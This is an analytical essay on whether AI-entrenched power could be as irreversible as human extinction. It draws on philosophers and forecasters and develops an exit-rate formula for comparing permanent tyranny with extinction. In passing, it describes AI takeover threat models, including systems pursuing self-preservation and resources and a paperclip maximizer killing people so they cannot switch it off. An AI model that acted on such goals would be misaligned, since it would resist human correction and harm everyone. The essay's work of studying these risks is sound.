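# Can AI-entrenched power be as irreversible as human extinction?

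## The risks being compared and why irreversibility matters

Existential risk research is the study of events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the twentieth century it dealt almost entirely with nuclear war, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *The precipice* (2020); today much of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on these dangers often rank them by whether anyone could undo the damage, putting irreversible harms first. Human extinction is the standard example of an irreversible harm. But AI may also change who holds power, how unequal societies are and how much their cultures resemble one another. If some of those changes would be about as hard to undo as extinction, the usual ranking needs to be reconsidered.

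In the first of two possible futures, humanity dies out, perhaps because of an engineered disease or an AI system that seizes the resources people need to live. A century later, the roads and dams are crumbling and nobody is left to mend them.

In the other future, almost everyone lives, but a few hundred people control the AI systems that run the army, the police, the tax office and most of the economy. Earlier rulers depended on soldiers and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but this group needs neither. Food is plentiful and daily life is tolerable for many people, but no election, strike or mutiny can remove the rulers, and their heirs will inherit the same systems. Which of the two futures is worse is a separate question from which is harder to undo, though the answer to one affects the answer to the other.

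### Extinction, takeover and systemic harm

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds two problems with defining the catastrophe simply as human extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will not support life forever, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. And if humans evolved into another species, or were replaced by beings with the same intelligence and capacity for feeling, the end of *Homo sapiens* would not have to be a loss. She therefore settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. For most purposes in the debate about AI, it is enough to define extinction as every human dying and nothing of comparable worth replacing us.

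An AI takeover is the loss of human control to AI systems whose goals differ from those of people, whether or not humans survive. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh traces the usual argument for this danger to two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any final goal, good or bad. The instrumental convergence thesis says that systems with very different final goals would still tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with nearly everything. In a well-known illustration, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible drives humans extinct, killing people so that they cannot turn it off and then using their bodies as material. A system with less use for that material might leave people alive but ignore their wishes.

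Systemic harm is large-scale damage, such as concentrated power or inequality, that arises from how people and institutions use AI rather than from one system's failure. It can occur even when every system involved does what its owner wants. One form is entrenched power, meaning control by a person, group or state that those subject to it can no longer remove by ordinary means. The second future above is an extreme example. It differs from an AI takeover in that humans still give the orders, but it may not be much better for everyone else, since the same kind of machinery would enforce those orders.

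### Why extinction has come first

Irreversibility is the degree to which a state of affairs, once reached, will not or cannot be undone. The argument for ranking extinction first on this ground is that other disasters leave survivors who can recover. After a war, famine or financial crash, they can rebuild, change their laws and try to avoid a repetition. Their losses may be terrible, but those losses eventually stop growing, and later generations get their chance. Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild and also eliminates everything later generations might have done. Two disasters could therefore cause similar suffering in the year they strike and still differ enormously in their total losses.

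The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early paper *Existential Risks* divides risks into endurable ones, which victims can recover from or at least cope with, and terminal ones, which annihilate or irreversibly cripple them. His examples of terminal outcomes for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. For a people, they are genocide and permanent enslavement. He defines an existential risk as a terminal risk on a global scale. Bostrom counts life imprisonment and permanent enslavement as terminal, even though the victims are alive, because they cannot get out.

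Kasirzadeh reports that researchers usually separate existential risks of AI from social or ethical ones by their scope and by their severity, meaning whether the effects are limited and recoverable or catastrophic and irreversible. One of her examples is a 2023 CNN interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. Hinton distinguished his own worries from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". The usual classification may be correct, but it assumes an answer to the empirical question of how hard social harms would be to reverse once they had become severe.

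The short argument also has a gap between its premise, that a disaster leaves survivors, and its conclusion, that somebody can repair the damage. The conclusion usually follows, but not if the disaster is that the survivors lose the means to act. In the second future, billions of people are alive, but if the rulers' machinery works as intended, none of those who want to repair the damage can do so.

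### Definitions that already include a permanent dystopia

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The last two words have been part of the idea for a long time. Bostrom's definition of 2013 covers the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and also the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The paper in which he gave it, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts the possibilities into four classes, using the notion of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature come close to the highest achievable level:

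- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilization collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that is dismal and beyond remedy.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

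Only the first class, extinction, requires everyone to die early. A world regime that no one could ever remove would count as stagnation if it held technology back, and as flawed realization if it did not.

Ord's definition of 2020 is shorter: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". As Greaves notes, this is essentially Bostrom's definition without the separate mention of extinction, which Ord can omit because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord describes the loss of potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, and he distinguishes three forms. There can be a world without humans, a world without civilization because a collapse proved unrecoverable, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization is intact but has little or no value. (A lock-in, in the wider literature, is an event after which some feature of the long-run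 future that had been open is largely settled.)

So neither author's definition gives extinction priority over a dystopia that is equally permanent and about equally bad. But some work on existential risk still leaves dystopias out. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, follows Bostrom's definition and acknowledges that it includes "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". The review then covers only the scenarios that relate to extinction, and uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. This is reasonable for a review of extinction, but someone who read about existential risk only in such works might not realize that it can include tyranny.

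Calling a permanent dystopia a catastrophe may even be less controversial than calling extinction one. Greaves points out that totalism, the view that a world's goodness is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, naturally implies that extinction would be extremely bad. This is much less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, or that give relieving suffering a strong priority over happiness. She suggests that people who hold such views would probably still count a totalitarian takeover of the world as a catastrophe.

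How permanent must it be, though? Greaves imagines a global dictatorship whose technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but which has a chance of around 1% of being overthrown. If "potential" meant the best future that is still possible, this dictatorship would destroy almost none of it, because the best future remains possible. She thinks this is the wrong result and that the definition should turn on probabilities. Her proposal, in simplified form, is that an event C is an existential catastrophe if

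E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction below one. Extinction supplies the yardstick, and anything that costs nearly as much counts. Suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction and that an overthrow would restore everything. The takeover then costs 99% of what extinction would cost, and it qualifies. Suppose instead that life under the dictatorship is half as good as the future people would otherwise have had. The expected loss falls to about 50%, and it may not qualify, although the regime is exactly as hard to remove as before. Irreversibility is one factor in the calculation, and how bad the lasting state is makes up the other.

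Her discussion also brings out a practical difficulty, which is that nobody living just after such a takeover could be certain it was permanent. They could at most have good reason to think so, and any comparison with extinction therefore has to use estimates of how likely the regime is to end.

### The normal-technology ranking

Some researchers put the systemic harms first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Their normal-technology view is that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, as electricity did. They present this as the median outcome they expect and attach no probabilities to it.

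The essay covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user). It then turns to harms that are not catastrophic but reach well beyond any single system: entrenched bias and discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, the decline of the free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. Narayanan and Kapoor make the conditional claim that if AI is normal technology, these risks become "far more important than the catastrophic ones". They reason that such harms come from people and organizations using AI to pursue their own interests, with AI amplifying existing instabilities in society, and they cite the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial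 Revolution as precedent. They think these risks are extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

This ranking doesn't depend on irreversibility. It rests in good part on their judgment that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurement resolved the uncertainty. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation now would remove the uncertainty. They also expect ordinary caution to catch dangerous systems early. For example, if a robot sent out for paperclips stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with more.

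They also do not accept the usual calculation involving irreversibility, in which a small probability of extinction multiplied by an immense loss outweighs everything else. They argue that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, and that forecasters' numbers differ by orders of magnitude. The size of the loss also depends on contested moral views about people who do not yet exist.

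The order of priority matters because the remedies for the two risks conflict, and a government cannot fully pursue both. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defending against a superintelligence calls for central control over AI, while defending against people who use AI to dominate others calls for spreading the technology and preventing the concentration of power.

Those who prioritize systemic harms can still argue from irreversibility. If extinction ranks high among risks because it is so hard to undo, then a systemic harm that is nearly as hard to undo should rank close to it, and above it if that harm is also much more likely. This argument requires a way to measure how hard a state is to undo and an account of how valuable it is to keep choices open. It also requires disagreeing with Narayanan and Kapoor, who think systemic harms are unlikely to be existential, meaning both permanent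 and drastic. Their essay does not specify which of the two they doubt. If they doubt permanence, they are rejecting the premise that these harms are nearly as hard to undo as extinction.

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk comes closest to connecting the two camps. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She quotes Ord as taking catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. On that reading, a slow slide into tyranny might not count, even if it were permanent, because it had no decisive moment.

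Her account of the build-up borrows from systems analysis, the study of how interconnected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads along the connections, grows through feedback and pushes the whole system past a threshold. In politics, for example, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken at each turn. Her main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations all worsen together. In it, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. This thought experiment makes the path understandable but doesn't show that it is likely, and she leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work.

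Narayanan and Kapoor say that the shift of focus they recommend "roughly maps onto" Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative AI risks. They add that her accumulative risks still depend largely on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, whereas they are concerned with the current path of capitalism.

Another difference matters more for entrenched power. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in collapse, when institutions have become too fragile to withstand a shock, whereas the regime in the second future lasts because its institutions are robust. Such a regime could well come about as she describes, through many small steps with no single moment of defeat, but its danger would lie in its stability. To judge how stable it would be, one has to ask what has brought down such regimes before and whether AI would prevent that from happening again.

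## What irreversible means and how to measure it

People call a change irreversible for different reasons. A regime may be too strong for anyone to overthrow, or the only people able to dissolve it may not want to. A cleared forest may take a thousand years to grow back. Someone comparing entrenched power with extinction can easily show that a change is irreversible in one of these senses and then draw a conclusion that depends on another, so it helps to separate them before measuring irreversibility.

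### Four senses of the word

Environmentalists use "irreversible" to mean a large-scale change in conditions that is permanent or nearly so. The change must also be for the worse and big enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it gives nobody a reason to take special precautions. Without these limits, the word would cover everything that happens. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that because time runs in one direction, every loss is in some sense final. A couple who spend July in Greece, for example, can never spend that July anywhere else. He adds that any act becomes irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough.

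His reply also applies to politics. Even if a dictator falls after ten years, the people he killed are still dead and the survivors cannot get those years back. Reversal here can only mean that the damage stops growing.

The word "irreversible" can simply describe a change, or it can also imply that the change is bad. The philosopher Neil Manson, in *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. A physicist who calls the burning of a log irreversible is only describing it, whereas a doctor who calls a patient's paralysis irreversible normally means that it is bad and that no treatment will cure it. In debates about AI the word usually implies that the change is bad, although some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, would be better if they were permanent.

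Apart from the trivial sense, "irreversible" has four meanings. In the strictest, nobody can undo the change by any means. Human extinction would qualify, unless another species eventually built a civilization comparable to ours. It is hard to think of a political order that would qualify. Even a government that its subjects could not challenge might lose a war, split over the succession or collapse after an unforeseen accident.

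Far more often, people could undo the change but are unwilling to do what that would take. Sunstein suspects that reversibility is a continuum, with no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible. People can restore developed land and even lost forests if they spend enough, so the useful question is how much restoration would cost. The economist Aviel Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion. In his account, it depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them and how far people will accept a substitute. The obstacle need not be money. Suppose that the only way to remove the rulers in the second future was to destroy the data centers that also ran the hospitals and the water supply. People could still rebel, but most would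 sensibly decide not to.

A change may also be very easy to undo and still last, because the people who could undo it never choose to. The rulers of the second future could hold an election next week. Judges have dealt with a mild form of this problem. American law requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it, and in 1989 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, considered what harm an agency does by going ahead first. Part of his answer, which Sunstein quotes, is that officials have an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". An agency that reads the study when a road is nearly finished can still abandon the road, but it is less likely to do so.

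Whether entrenched power is irreversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. A dictator can easily end his dictatorship, but his subjects may find it almost impossible. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, defines the extreme case as one where AI enables a few people to disempower the majority, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". It later describes power that others cannot easily contest or override. This much weaker claim is probably more accurate, because it allows for a difficult revolt and for rulers who change their minds.

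Finally, some losses remain after people have repaired everything they can. Sunstein takes this idea from environmental ethics, which treats a species or a wild river as unique. Neither money nor another river can replace a wild river, because a newly dug channel would lack its history. He adds that irreplaceable things are not infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) includes losses about which something can be done, but not enough, and others where outsiders may never know whether it was enough. Entrenched power could cause many such losses. If a regime suppressed a language for three generations and then fell, its successors could open schools and pay reparations, but the last people who grew up speaking the language would be dead.

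Sunstein also has an economic conception of irreversibility, on which a final step is bad because it destroys option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people have better information. His *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should in effect buy an option to prevent it later. His *Irreversibility* (2010) returns to the distinction between lost options and unique losses, and also considers public health and medicine. Option value is a reason to care about irreversibility in any of the four senses. It can count against a precaution as well as for it, because money spent on the precaution usually can't be recovered either.

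### The criterion in European AI law

Governments have used irreversibility as a test for decades. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference, refers to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Read literally, the phrase would cover damage that is irreversible but minor, such as the loss of wisdom teeth. European AI law is worded more carefully.

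The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on AI systems in high-risk uses, and Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to the high-risk list. Under Article 7(2), the Commission must consider, among other criteria, how far the outcome of using a system is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means for correcting it. This criterion treats irreversibility as a matter of how hard an outcome is to undo. But under the same article, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". The Commission can only add uses that threaten one of those three, so nearly every candidate will meet the criterion, and it can do little to distinguish serious harms from permanent ones. Two other criteria are closer to entrenched power. The Commission must consider whether the people affected can reasonably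 opt out, and whether there is an imbalance of power between them and whoever uses the system.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists being "difficult or impossible to reverse" as one characteristic that can help identify a systemic risk. Systemic risk is a legal term here for dangers specific to the most capable models, and differs from systemic harm as used above. The code's definition of "difficult or impossible to reverse" covers both the strict and the costly senses of irreversible, since it includes permanent changes as well as persistent ones that would take extraordinary effort to repair. Even though concentration of power might be hard to reverse, it is not among the four risks that companies must examine in every case: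 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Neither text gives a scale for irreversibility, so a company or official could not use them to judge whether a harm lasting fifty years is closer to a temporary harm or a permanent one.

### Three definitions of lock-in

Writers on the long-term future more often use the term "lock-in" than "irreversible", and they disagree about how to treat rulers who could change course but will not. Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition fits a regime that everyone wants to remove but nobody can, but it fits a contented dictator poorly, because he could quickly change almost anything about his regime.

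Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman raise a related objection in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Applying Ord's definition requires deciding whose abilities count and which options they have. They say this is often difficult, for instance with beings whose creators made them dislike certain changes. An AI system that enforces a constitution might have the technical means to rewrite it but no inclination ever to do so. Whether the constitution is "almost impossible to change" then depends on whether the system counts as able to change it, and that question may have no good answer.

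They therefore define lock-in by what an observer could predict. Before a feature of the future locks in, its long-run outcome is notably uncertain. Afterwards the uncertainty is much smaller, and only a narrow set of outcomes still has a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one of their examples. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. Ordinary people know less than this observer, so they can sensibly say that an institution is 50% likely to be very stable, meaning there is a 50% chance that the observer would be nearly sure it will last.

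On this definition the contented dictator counts if the observer could tell that he would never step down. But as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, the definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to impose one person's current opinions forever from a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and is willing, but unlikely, to change its mind. Both futures are predictable, and most people would want to prevent only the first. Finnveden and colleagues also think that some stability could be good, for example in an institution that only democratic voting or moral reflection could alter.

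In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but finds that it sets no clear threshold because it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable". He prefers the concept of path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. He focuses on effects that could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and change what one should predict about the value of the future.

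MacAskill's approach has the advantage of covering changes that do not freeze anything in place. A society might keep changing from decade to decade but be unable to escape a cycle of booms and busts. Or either the United States or China might come to dominate the world after AI far surpasses human ability. Even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition, which country had won could still matter for a very long time.

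A definition based on path dependence handles inevitable disasters badly. If every likely course of history led to the same world tyranny, the tyranny would not be path dependent, even if nobody could ever remove it. Finnveden and colleagues would not call its arrival a lock-in either, since there was no uncertainty to reduce. Excluding such cases makes sense for someone deciding what to do now, because nobody can prevent an inevitable tyranny, but not for someone asking how hard the tyranny would be to undo once it existed.

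### The exit rate

MacAskill's comparison with the lifetime of civilization suggests measuring irreversibility by an entrenched state's exit rate, the yearly probability that it ends. At a constant rate of 1 in 200, such states last 200 years on average. A little over a third last longer than that, and fewer than 1% reach a thousand years. The exit rate does not distinguish between regimes that survive because nobody can overthrow them, because the losses from a revolt would be too great, or because their rulers never choose to leave, so it avoids the dispute over Ord's definition.

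To compare such a state with extinction, suppose that civilization yields one unit of value a year and has a constant yearly chance r of ending. It lasts 1/r years on average, so extinction today loses 1/r units. Now suppose that an entrenched state destroys a share d of each year's value, that it has exit rate h, and that its end restores everything. The harm continues until either the state or civilization ends. If the two rates are small and independent, one of these happens at a combined rate of h + r. The harm therefore lasts 1/(h + r) years on average and costs d/(h + r) units. Dividing by the loss from extinction gives

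relative loss = d × r/(h + r).

The fraction r/(h + r) is the probability that civilization ends before anyone undoes the entrenched state. The relative loss is therefore how bad the state is, multiplied by the chance that it proves permanent. Sunstein describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier of a harm's size, and in this formula the fraction is the factor that scales the harm. The relative loss is also the ratio that Greaves compares with her threshold α to decide whether an event is an existential catastrophe.

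The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and reasonable people could choose values a hundred times larger or smaller. Suppose the entrenched state destroys half of each year's value (d = 0.5) and civilization otherwise lasts 10,000 years on average (r = 1/10,000). A state that lasts 200 years on average would then destroy about 1% as much value as extinction would, and one that lasts 100,000 years on average would destroy about 45% as much.

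| Average duration of the state, if civilization survives | Loss relative to extinction, r = 1/10,000 | Loss relative to extinction, r = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 1% | 33% |
| 10,000 years | 25% | 50% |
| 100,000 years | 45% | 50% |
| Permanent | 50% | 50% |

So a tyranny that outlived everyone's great-grandchildren would still be a small loss compared with extinction if civilization had a long future. However low the exit rate, the relative loss cannot exceed d. The loss can equal that of extinction only if the tyranny has no value at all (d = 1), and can exceed it only if the tyranny is worse than nothing.

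The right-hand column assumes that civilization has a 1 in 100 chance of ending each year. Extinction then destroys an expected century instead of a hundred centuries, and the loss from a 200-year tyranny is a third as large. People who expect humanity to die out fairly soon anyway should therefore see the two harms as much closer in size. Discounting later years at a steady rate has the same effect as adding that rate to r. Counting only the interests of people now alive has a similar effect, since nearly all of them will be dead in a hundred years. But r has to be a lasting risk. If the danger is confined to the next few decades, a civilization that gets through them has a long future, and the left-hand column is the better guide.

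In practice nobody would know which row applied. Suppose a new regime has a 10% chance of being permanent and a 90% chance of being the 200-year kind, with r back at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then about 6% of extinction's, and 85% of that comes from the permanent case. Averaging the exit rates first would understate the loss, giving a rate of about 1 in 220 and a relative loss of only 1%. Anyone estimating how bad entrenched power would be should therefore focus less on how long such regimes typically last and more on the probability that a particular regime never ends.

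That probability is also the hardest part to learn from experience. A regime with an annual exit rate of 1 in 1,000 would almost certainly survive its first thirty years, but one with a rate of 1 in 20 would still have about a one-in-five chance of doing so. Thirty years without a revolt would therefore be fairly weak evidence of permanence. If the regime were still standing after 500 years, the 10% chance of permanence should have risen to well over half, but estimates are needed much sooner. Early estimates have to come mostly from understanding what keeps the regime in power and what has removed others like it.

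### What the formula leaves out

The formula depends on assumptions that real cases would break, such as a constant exit rate. MacAskill describes rulers who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure 20 more, then use those to secure 40, and so on. Even with a 10% risk of losing power in each period, they would have about a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years. If the exit rate had stayed at the level estimated from their first decade, roughly 1 in 100 per year, ruling that long would have been virtually impossible.

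Another assumption is that everything goes back to normal when the state ends. Some losses may be permanent, like that of the suppressed language. If every year after the fall of the 200-year regime is worth 2% less than it would have been, the total relative loss rises from 1% to about 3%, so the small permanent loss does more harm than two centuries at half value. The regime's successor may also be just as bad. If one dictator replaces another, the rate at which individual dictators fall is high but the rate at which dictatorship ends is low. The exit rate therefore depends, as in Sunstein's point about description, on whether the state is defined as rule by one man, by his party or by any small group.

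The formula also leaves out any effect the entrenched state has on the chance of extinction. A world government might prevent nuclear war, or it might blunder into a disaster that a more divided world would have avoided. If a permanent regime halved the value of every year and also halved the yearly risk of extinction, this method would count no loss, because civilization would last twice as long on average at half the value. Few people would accept that as a full account of the regime, which suggests that adding up value over time misses some of what they object to in tyranny.

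The formula also leaves out part of what people object to in extinction. It counts extinction only as a loss of future value, so the deaths of eight billion people matter only because of the years of value they cut off. Most people believe that killing someone wrongs that person, beyond the loss of the good that the rest of their life would have contained. An extinction caused by war, an engineered disease or a hostile AI system would wrong everyone alive in this way. Someone who gives this wrong much weight may consider extinction worse even where the formula makes the two losses nearly equal.

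## How final human extinction and an AI takeover would be

The comparison with entrenched power has so far treated extinction as a total and permanent loss, and much of that loss is certain. If every human died, eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives, and no more children would be born. Every language, religion, friendship and research project would end, with nobody left to resume it. Entrenched states have an exit rate, but this part of extinction has none, because no later event could revive the dead or give them descendants.

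Human extinction would certainly also prevent later generations from being born, a point that The New York Review of Books credits the writer Jonathan Schell and the astronomer Carl Sagan with raising about nuclear weapons. But it is less obvious that extinction would permanently end the happiness, knowledge or art for which some people value the future.

### Whether another civilization would take our place

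In the essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) describes two ways civilization might return after human extinction. First, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that some other species would develop high intelligence, a culture that accumulates knowledge, and advanced technology. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before the Earth became uninhabitable. Second, even if nothing on Earth ever rebuilt civilization, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If he is right, preventing human extinction has more effect on who occupies the region than on whether anyone does.

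He concludes that preventing extinction could be worth, for example, 75% less than it seems when one ignores replacements. He does not set out the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the chance that another species rebuilds civilization, and a the chance that aliens arrive if no species does. The region then stays empty with probability (1 − p)(1 − a), which is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Let v be the value of a replacement civilization as a share of the value of ours. The future value that extinction destroys, as a share of what it would destroy if nobody ever replaced us, is

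1 − v × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)].

If replacements are exactly as good as we are (v = 1), this comes to 25%, which is MacAskill's reduction of 75%.

The previous section measured the losses from entrenched states relative to extinction, assuming that nothing would make up for extinction. If extinction would destroy only a quarter as much value as assumed, those relative losses are four times as large. The loss from the state that halved the value of every year and would probably never end rises from 45% to about 180% of the loss from extinction. The loss from the 200-year state rises from 1% to about 4%. The losses from entrenched states don't shrink in the same way, because a civilization that still exists leaves no room for a replacement. On these assumptions, any permanent regime that destroyed more than a quarter of the future's value would be worse than extinction.

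This startling result depends on two probabilities that MacAskill presents as his own impressions. He cites only his earlier book for the first, and two papers on how common alien civilizations are likely to be for the second. He also warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would seriously threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If the disaster ruined the Earth for other species too, only the aliens would remain. The loss from extinction would then be 50% of the full amount, and the near-permanent state would score about 90%.

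In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online written debate that Toby Tremlett ran in March 2025, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that evolution may be unlikely to produce a humanlike technological culture again, even if other mammals survive. Some traits evolve repeatedly in separate lineages, as wings did in birds, bats and insects, but he finds it plausible that cumulative culture is not one of them. He therefore thinks an engineered pandemic is perhaps the main way intelligent life from Earth could end, even though it would leave most other species unharmed. If the chance of a new technological species were 10% and the alien estimate stayed at 50%, the region would have a 45% chance of remaining empty, and the near-permanent state would be about as bad as extinction.

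In the same debate, MacAskill tentatively put the chance of passing a point of no return this century at 1–5%. By this he meant that humans and most other mammals die out and no technological species ever evolves again.

The value of the replacements is even harder to estimate. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, an essay on whether saving humanity does good overall, suggests that animals, aliens or uncontrolled AI might settle space after us and do worse with it. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* compares our civilization with other space-faring ones and reports little progress on which would be better. It includes the argument that if there is no objective moral truth for every species to discover, our descendants are more likely than other species to carry out values like ours. But intelligent species might converge on similar goals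 anyway. If a replacement were half as good as human civilization, the loss from extinction would be about 63% of the full amount, and the near-permanent state would score 73%. If replacements were a third better than us, extinction would cause no loss. MacAskill accepts that anyone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-term future must believe the alternatives would not be much better.

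The two calculations also use different timescales. The 45% and 1% figures assumed that human civilization would last 10,000 years on average, but a new species would almost certainly need far longer to evolve. It would therefore find no humans on Earth whether they died out today or 10,000 years from now, so its arrival would not offset any of the loss from extinction today. The discount makes sense only if humans would otherwise have survived for hundreds of millions of years and prevented a new species from taking their place.

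The 45% figure still holds after this correction, because it applies to any state that halves each year's value and has a 91% chance of lasting as long as civilization does. The 1% figure no longer holds, because if civilization would last 500 million years on average, a 200-year regime destroys about 0.00002% as much value as extinction, and even four times that is less than one part in a million. So the replacement argument can give us more reason to take near-permanent regimes seriously, but it gives almost no extra reason to take seriously those that last only centuries.

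### What a replacement could not restore

MacAskill's discount, like the exit-rate formula, leaves out the wrong done to the people who die. He says elsewhere in the series that special obligations to people alive now also matter and generally favor work on survival.

Another reply concerns human projects. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important work undone. He contrasts this with the view that extinction is bad because it prevents the welfare people would otherwise have enjoyed. A new species could produce as much welfare as we would have, but it would be starting its own history and could not complete ours. This reply only partly distinguishes extinction from a permanent tyranny, which might let mathematicians finish their proofs but would stop people from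 ever completing the just society that generations had tried to build.

Kaczmarek and Beard appeal to the past instead, arguing that extinction would wrong earlier generations by wasting their sacrifices. Finneron-Burns (2021) objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice, and that their argument assumes without support that existence itself is an important benefit. Even if she is wrong, a permanent tyranny would waste many of the same sacrifices, such as those of people who died fighting for self-government.

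The philosopher Walter Glannon gives the future much less weight because he holds that merely possible people have no rights or interests, and that after extinction the world would be good or bad for no one. His view removes most of the case for treating extinction as uniquely terrible, without relying on aliens, but it doesn't make tyranny any less bad. People born under a permanent regime would be actual people, and the regime would be bad for them.

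Mogensen's defense of extinction's special status seems to be the strongest. "Extinction is forever," he said in the debate, whereas the effects of changing a society's values or institutions may fade unless some lock-in event preserves them. We already know that an extinct species will stay extinct, but anyone who claims that a regime will last as long has to identify what would keep it in place. MacAskill replied that he considers lock-in this century quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought much about it.

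### When the AI survives

An AI takeover differs from other possible causes of human extinction because the AI would survive. MacAskill expects that AI systems that disempowered humanity, or even killed everyone, would probably build a growing civilization of their own. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes an awkward consequence of the view that only the end of civilization has lasting effects. That view gives people a reason to keep some civilization going, but the reason does not extend to preventing an AI takeover, because a civilization that originated with humans would continue under AI.

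Apart from the deaths and suffering it causes, a takeover is bad because the AI's civilization would be worse than the one humans would have built. That is a judgment about whose values should shape the future, and people who fear human lock-in make the same kind of judgment. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think that we could judge an AI-run future yet be unable to judge whether the world would go better under American or Chinese domination.

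He considers the objection that human-run futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI-run one. He answers that human-run futures probably also vary dramatically in value. This establishes that both comparisons require moral judgment, but some moral judgments are much safer than others. People who disagree about America and China could still agree that a future led by either would be better than a galaxy filled with machines that feel nothing and make paperclips.

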